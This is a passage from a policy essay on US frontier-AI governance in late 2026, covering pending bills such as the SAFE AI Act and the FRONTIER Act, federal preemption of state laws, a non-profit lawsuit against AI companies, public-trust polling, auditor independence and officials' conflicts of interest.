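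Its greatest weakness is that most of the measures would not start for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. METR judged in November that AI had probably already doubled the speed of some of Anthropic's work on its models, so rules that take effect in mid-2028 might come after the change they are meant to control.

None of the three is close to becoming law. SAFE is still a discussion draft, and Maloy is the only Republican behind any of them. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, as of mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor. Democrats will control Congress from January, which should help, but Trump has promised not to restrict AI and can veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

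### Preemption

A federal law could also weaken oversight if it replaced stronger state laws. In 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and that December Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so this approach depends on persuading judges.

In Congress, support for overriding state AI laws has shrunk over six months. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed overriding state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Their original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have set national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the three December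 proposals overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

Companies usually defend preemption on grounds of cost, but the democratic argument is better. A company normally offers the same model in every state, so if California sets the strictest rule, people in Texas get a model shaped by Californian legislators they never voted for. A national rule would come from Congress, which represents both states.

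That argument works only if Congress passes a rule. If it overrides the states and replaces their laws with something weak, Texans and Californians will have less protection and no state legislature able to improve it. Hashim thought the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. OpenAI's blueprint suggested a middle course, "reverse federalism", in which federal law adopts what states have already passed or are considering (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Companies would then have a single set of rules, and Congress would not have to start from nothing. But if states can no longer experiment, Congress will have no new state laws to copy when the dangers change.

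A federal minimum that states may exceed avoids this problem but leaves some differences between state laws. That seems the smaller drawback while the technology is changing this fast, especially as the states' thresholds already exempt small companies.

### The companies' warnings in court

Rather than wait for legislators, the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

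The tactic is awkward for the companies. If their leaders meant the warnings, they have to explain why it is fair to impose the risk on people who never agreed to it, and playing down the warnings now would support everyone who called them marketing. Basu cites a Reuters report that Anthropic repeated the warning in its share prospectus, telling investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

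Courts generally let one side use the other's statements as evidence, but these statements prove less than the plaintiff must show. They are good evidence that the leaders believed in the danger and went ahead anyway, and weaker evidence that the danger is real, since a chief executive can be sincerely wrong. The prospectus is weaker evidence still, because companies list every serious risk they can think of to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits.

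The non-profits face legal obstacles too. Under this California law, a private group can sue only if it lost money or property because of the practice. A judge may also hesitate to use a statute written for unfair competition to halt a whole industry's research while legislatures are debating bills on that question. Even if the suit fails, it could bring internal documents to light, and it could lead executives to keep their fears to themselves. A law that requires companies to report dangers would reduce that second risk by making silence an offence.

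### Whom the public trusts

Americans don't have much confidence in either the companies or the government. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024. It found that 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The three-point gap means little because the questions described different tasks.

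Outside experts seem to have more public support. In a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, about seven in ten wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. But people who want experts to run the tests may not want them to decide what happens next. Someone could want METR to test a model, Congress to write the rule and a federal agency to enforce it.

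Both surveys came before the hacking incidents, the accord and the subpoenas, and opinion may have changed considerably since. Hashim and colleagues mention a newer poll, published in December 2026, which found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. People can want a slowdown while doubting that any president would carry it out well. The government also keeps its right to regulate when public confidence in it is low, just as Congress's laws still bind the many Americans who distrust Congress.

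### Authority, knowledge and interests

The government's limited expertise is the easiest of its weaknesses to exaggerate. A regulator needs to judge evidence, which takes fewer people than building a model, and the government knows more than the companies about weapons and espionage. Officials do know less about how to build frontier models, and none of the Force's four leaders made a career in AI research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors examine the companies, so that the public need not rely entirely on government expertise. A non-profit body whose standards need government approval would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

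They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. The accord requires none of this. Even without legal powers, the Force could ask for all three before the auditors start work, and a company that refused would face pressure to explain why.

Dependence on company information is harder to fix. The Force has asked companies to report incidents, but it can't tell whether they have reported them all. New York can fine a company for hiding an incident if the state finds out about it. The SAFE AI Act proposes placing government evaluators inside the companies, which would reduce this dependence more than any reporting rule. The evaluators would need protection from the pressures that METR's staff face, including the chance of a much better-paid job at a company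 they evaluate.

The administration has itself been secretive. In August it agreed with the leading companies on a voluntary framework for frontier models, but kept the rules private. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. There may be good reasons to hide the details of a cybersecurity test, but companies cannot follow rules they haven't seen, nor can voters judge officials on them. Secret rules agreed with the biggest firms are also what people worried about regulatory capture would expect.

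Officials' interests are the most serious problem. Sacks kept technology investments while he advised on AI policy. Before joining the government in 2025, Kupor was a managing partner at a16z, whose founders gave $50 million to the campaign for light regulation. Michael wrote the memo that called Anthropic a security risk, and a federal judge later found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. None of this proves that the Force will favour or punish anyone, and a former investor may understand the industry better than a career official. But it is fair to attack the motives of people who ask for public trust, and these officials are asking for it without a law limiting their powers.

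Trump has his own interests in AI. Basu writes that he increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy, and data centres and their equipment have helped to lift the economy and the stock market. Any president would find it hard to halt a model under these pressures. This is partly a reason to let an elected government decide, since it is supposed to weigh prosperity against safety, but it is also a reason for Congress to set the standard before a specific company and that quarter's growth are at stake.

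Even with a statute, officials might not act impartially. The SAFE AI Act would give emergency powers to the commerce secretary, whom the president can fire, and a secretary could use them against a company that had annoyed the White House. Anthropic's October draft addressed that risk by requiring the government to persuade a judge first, but this could take too long if a model were already spreading across the internet. Congress could instead let the secretary halt a model immediately, but have the order expire after perhaps 14 days unless a court had reviewed the evidence and agreed.
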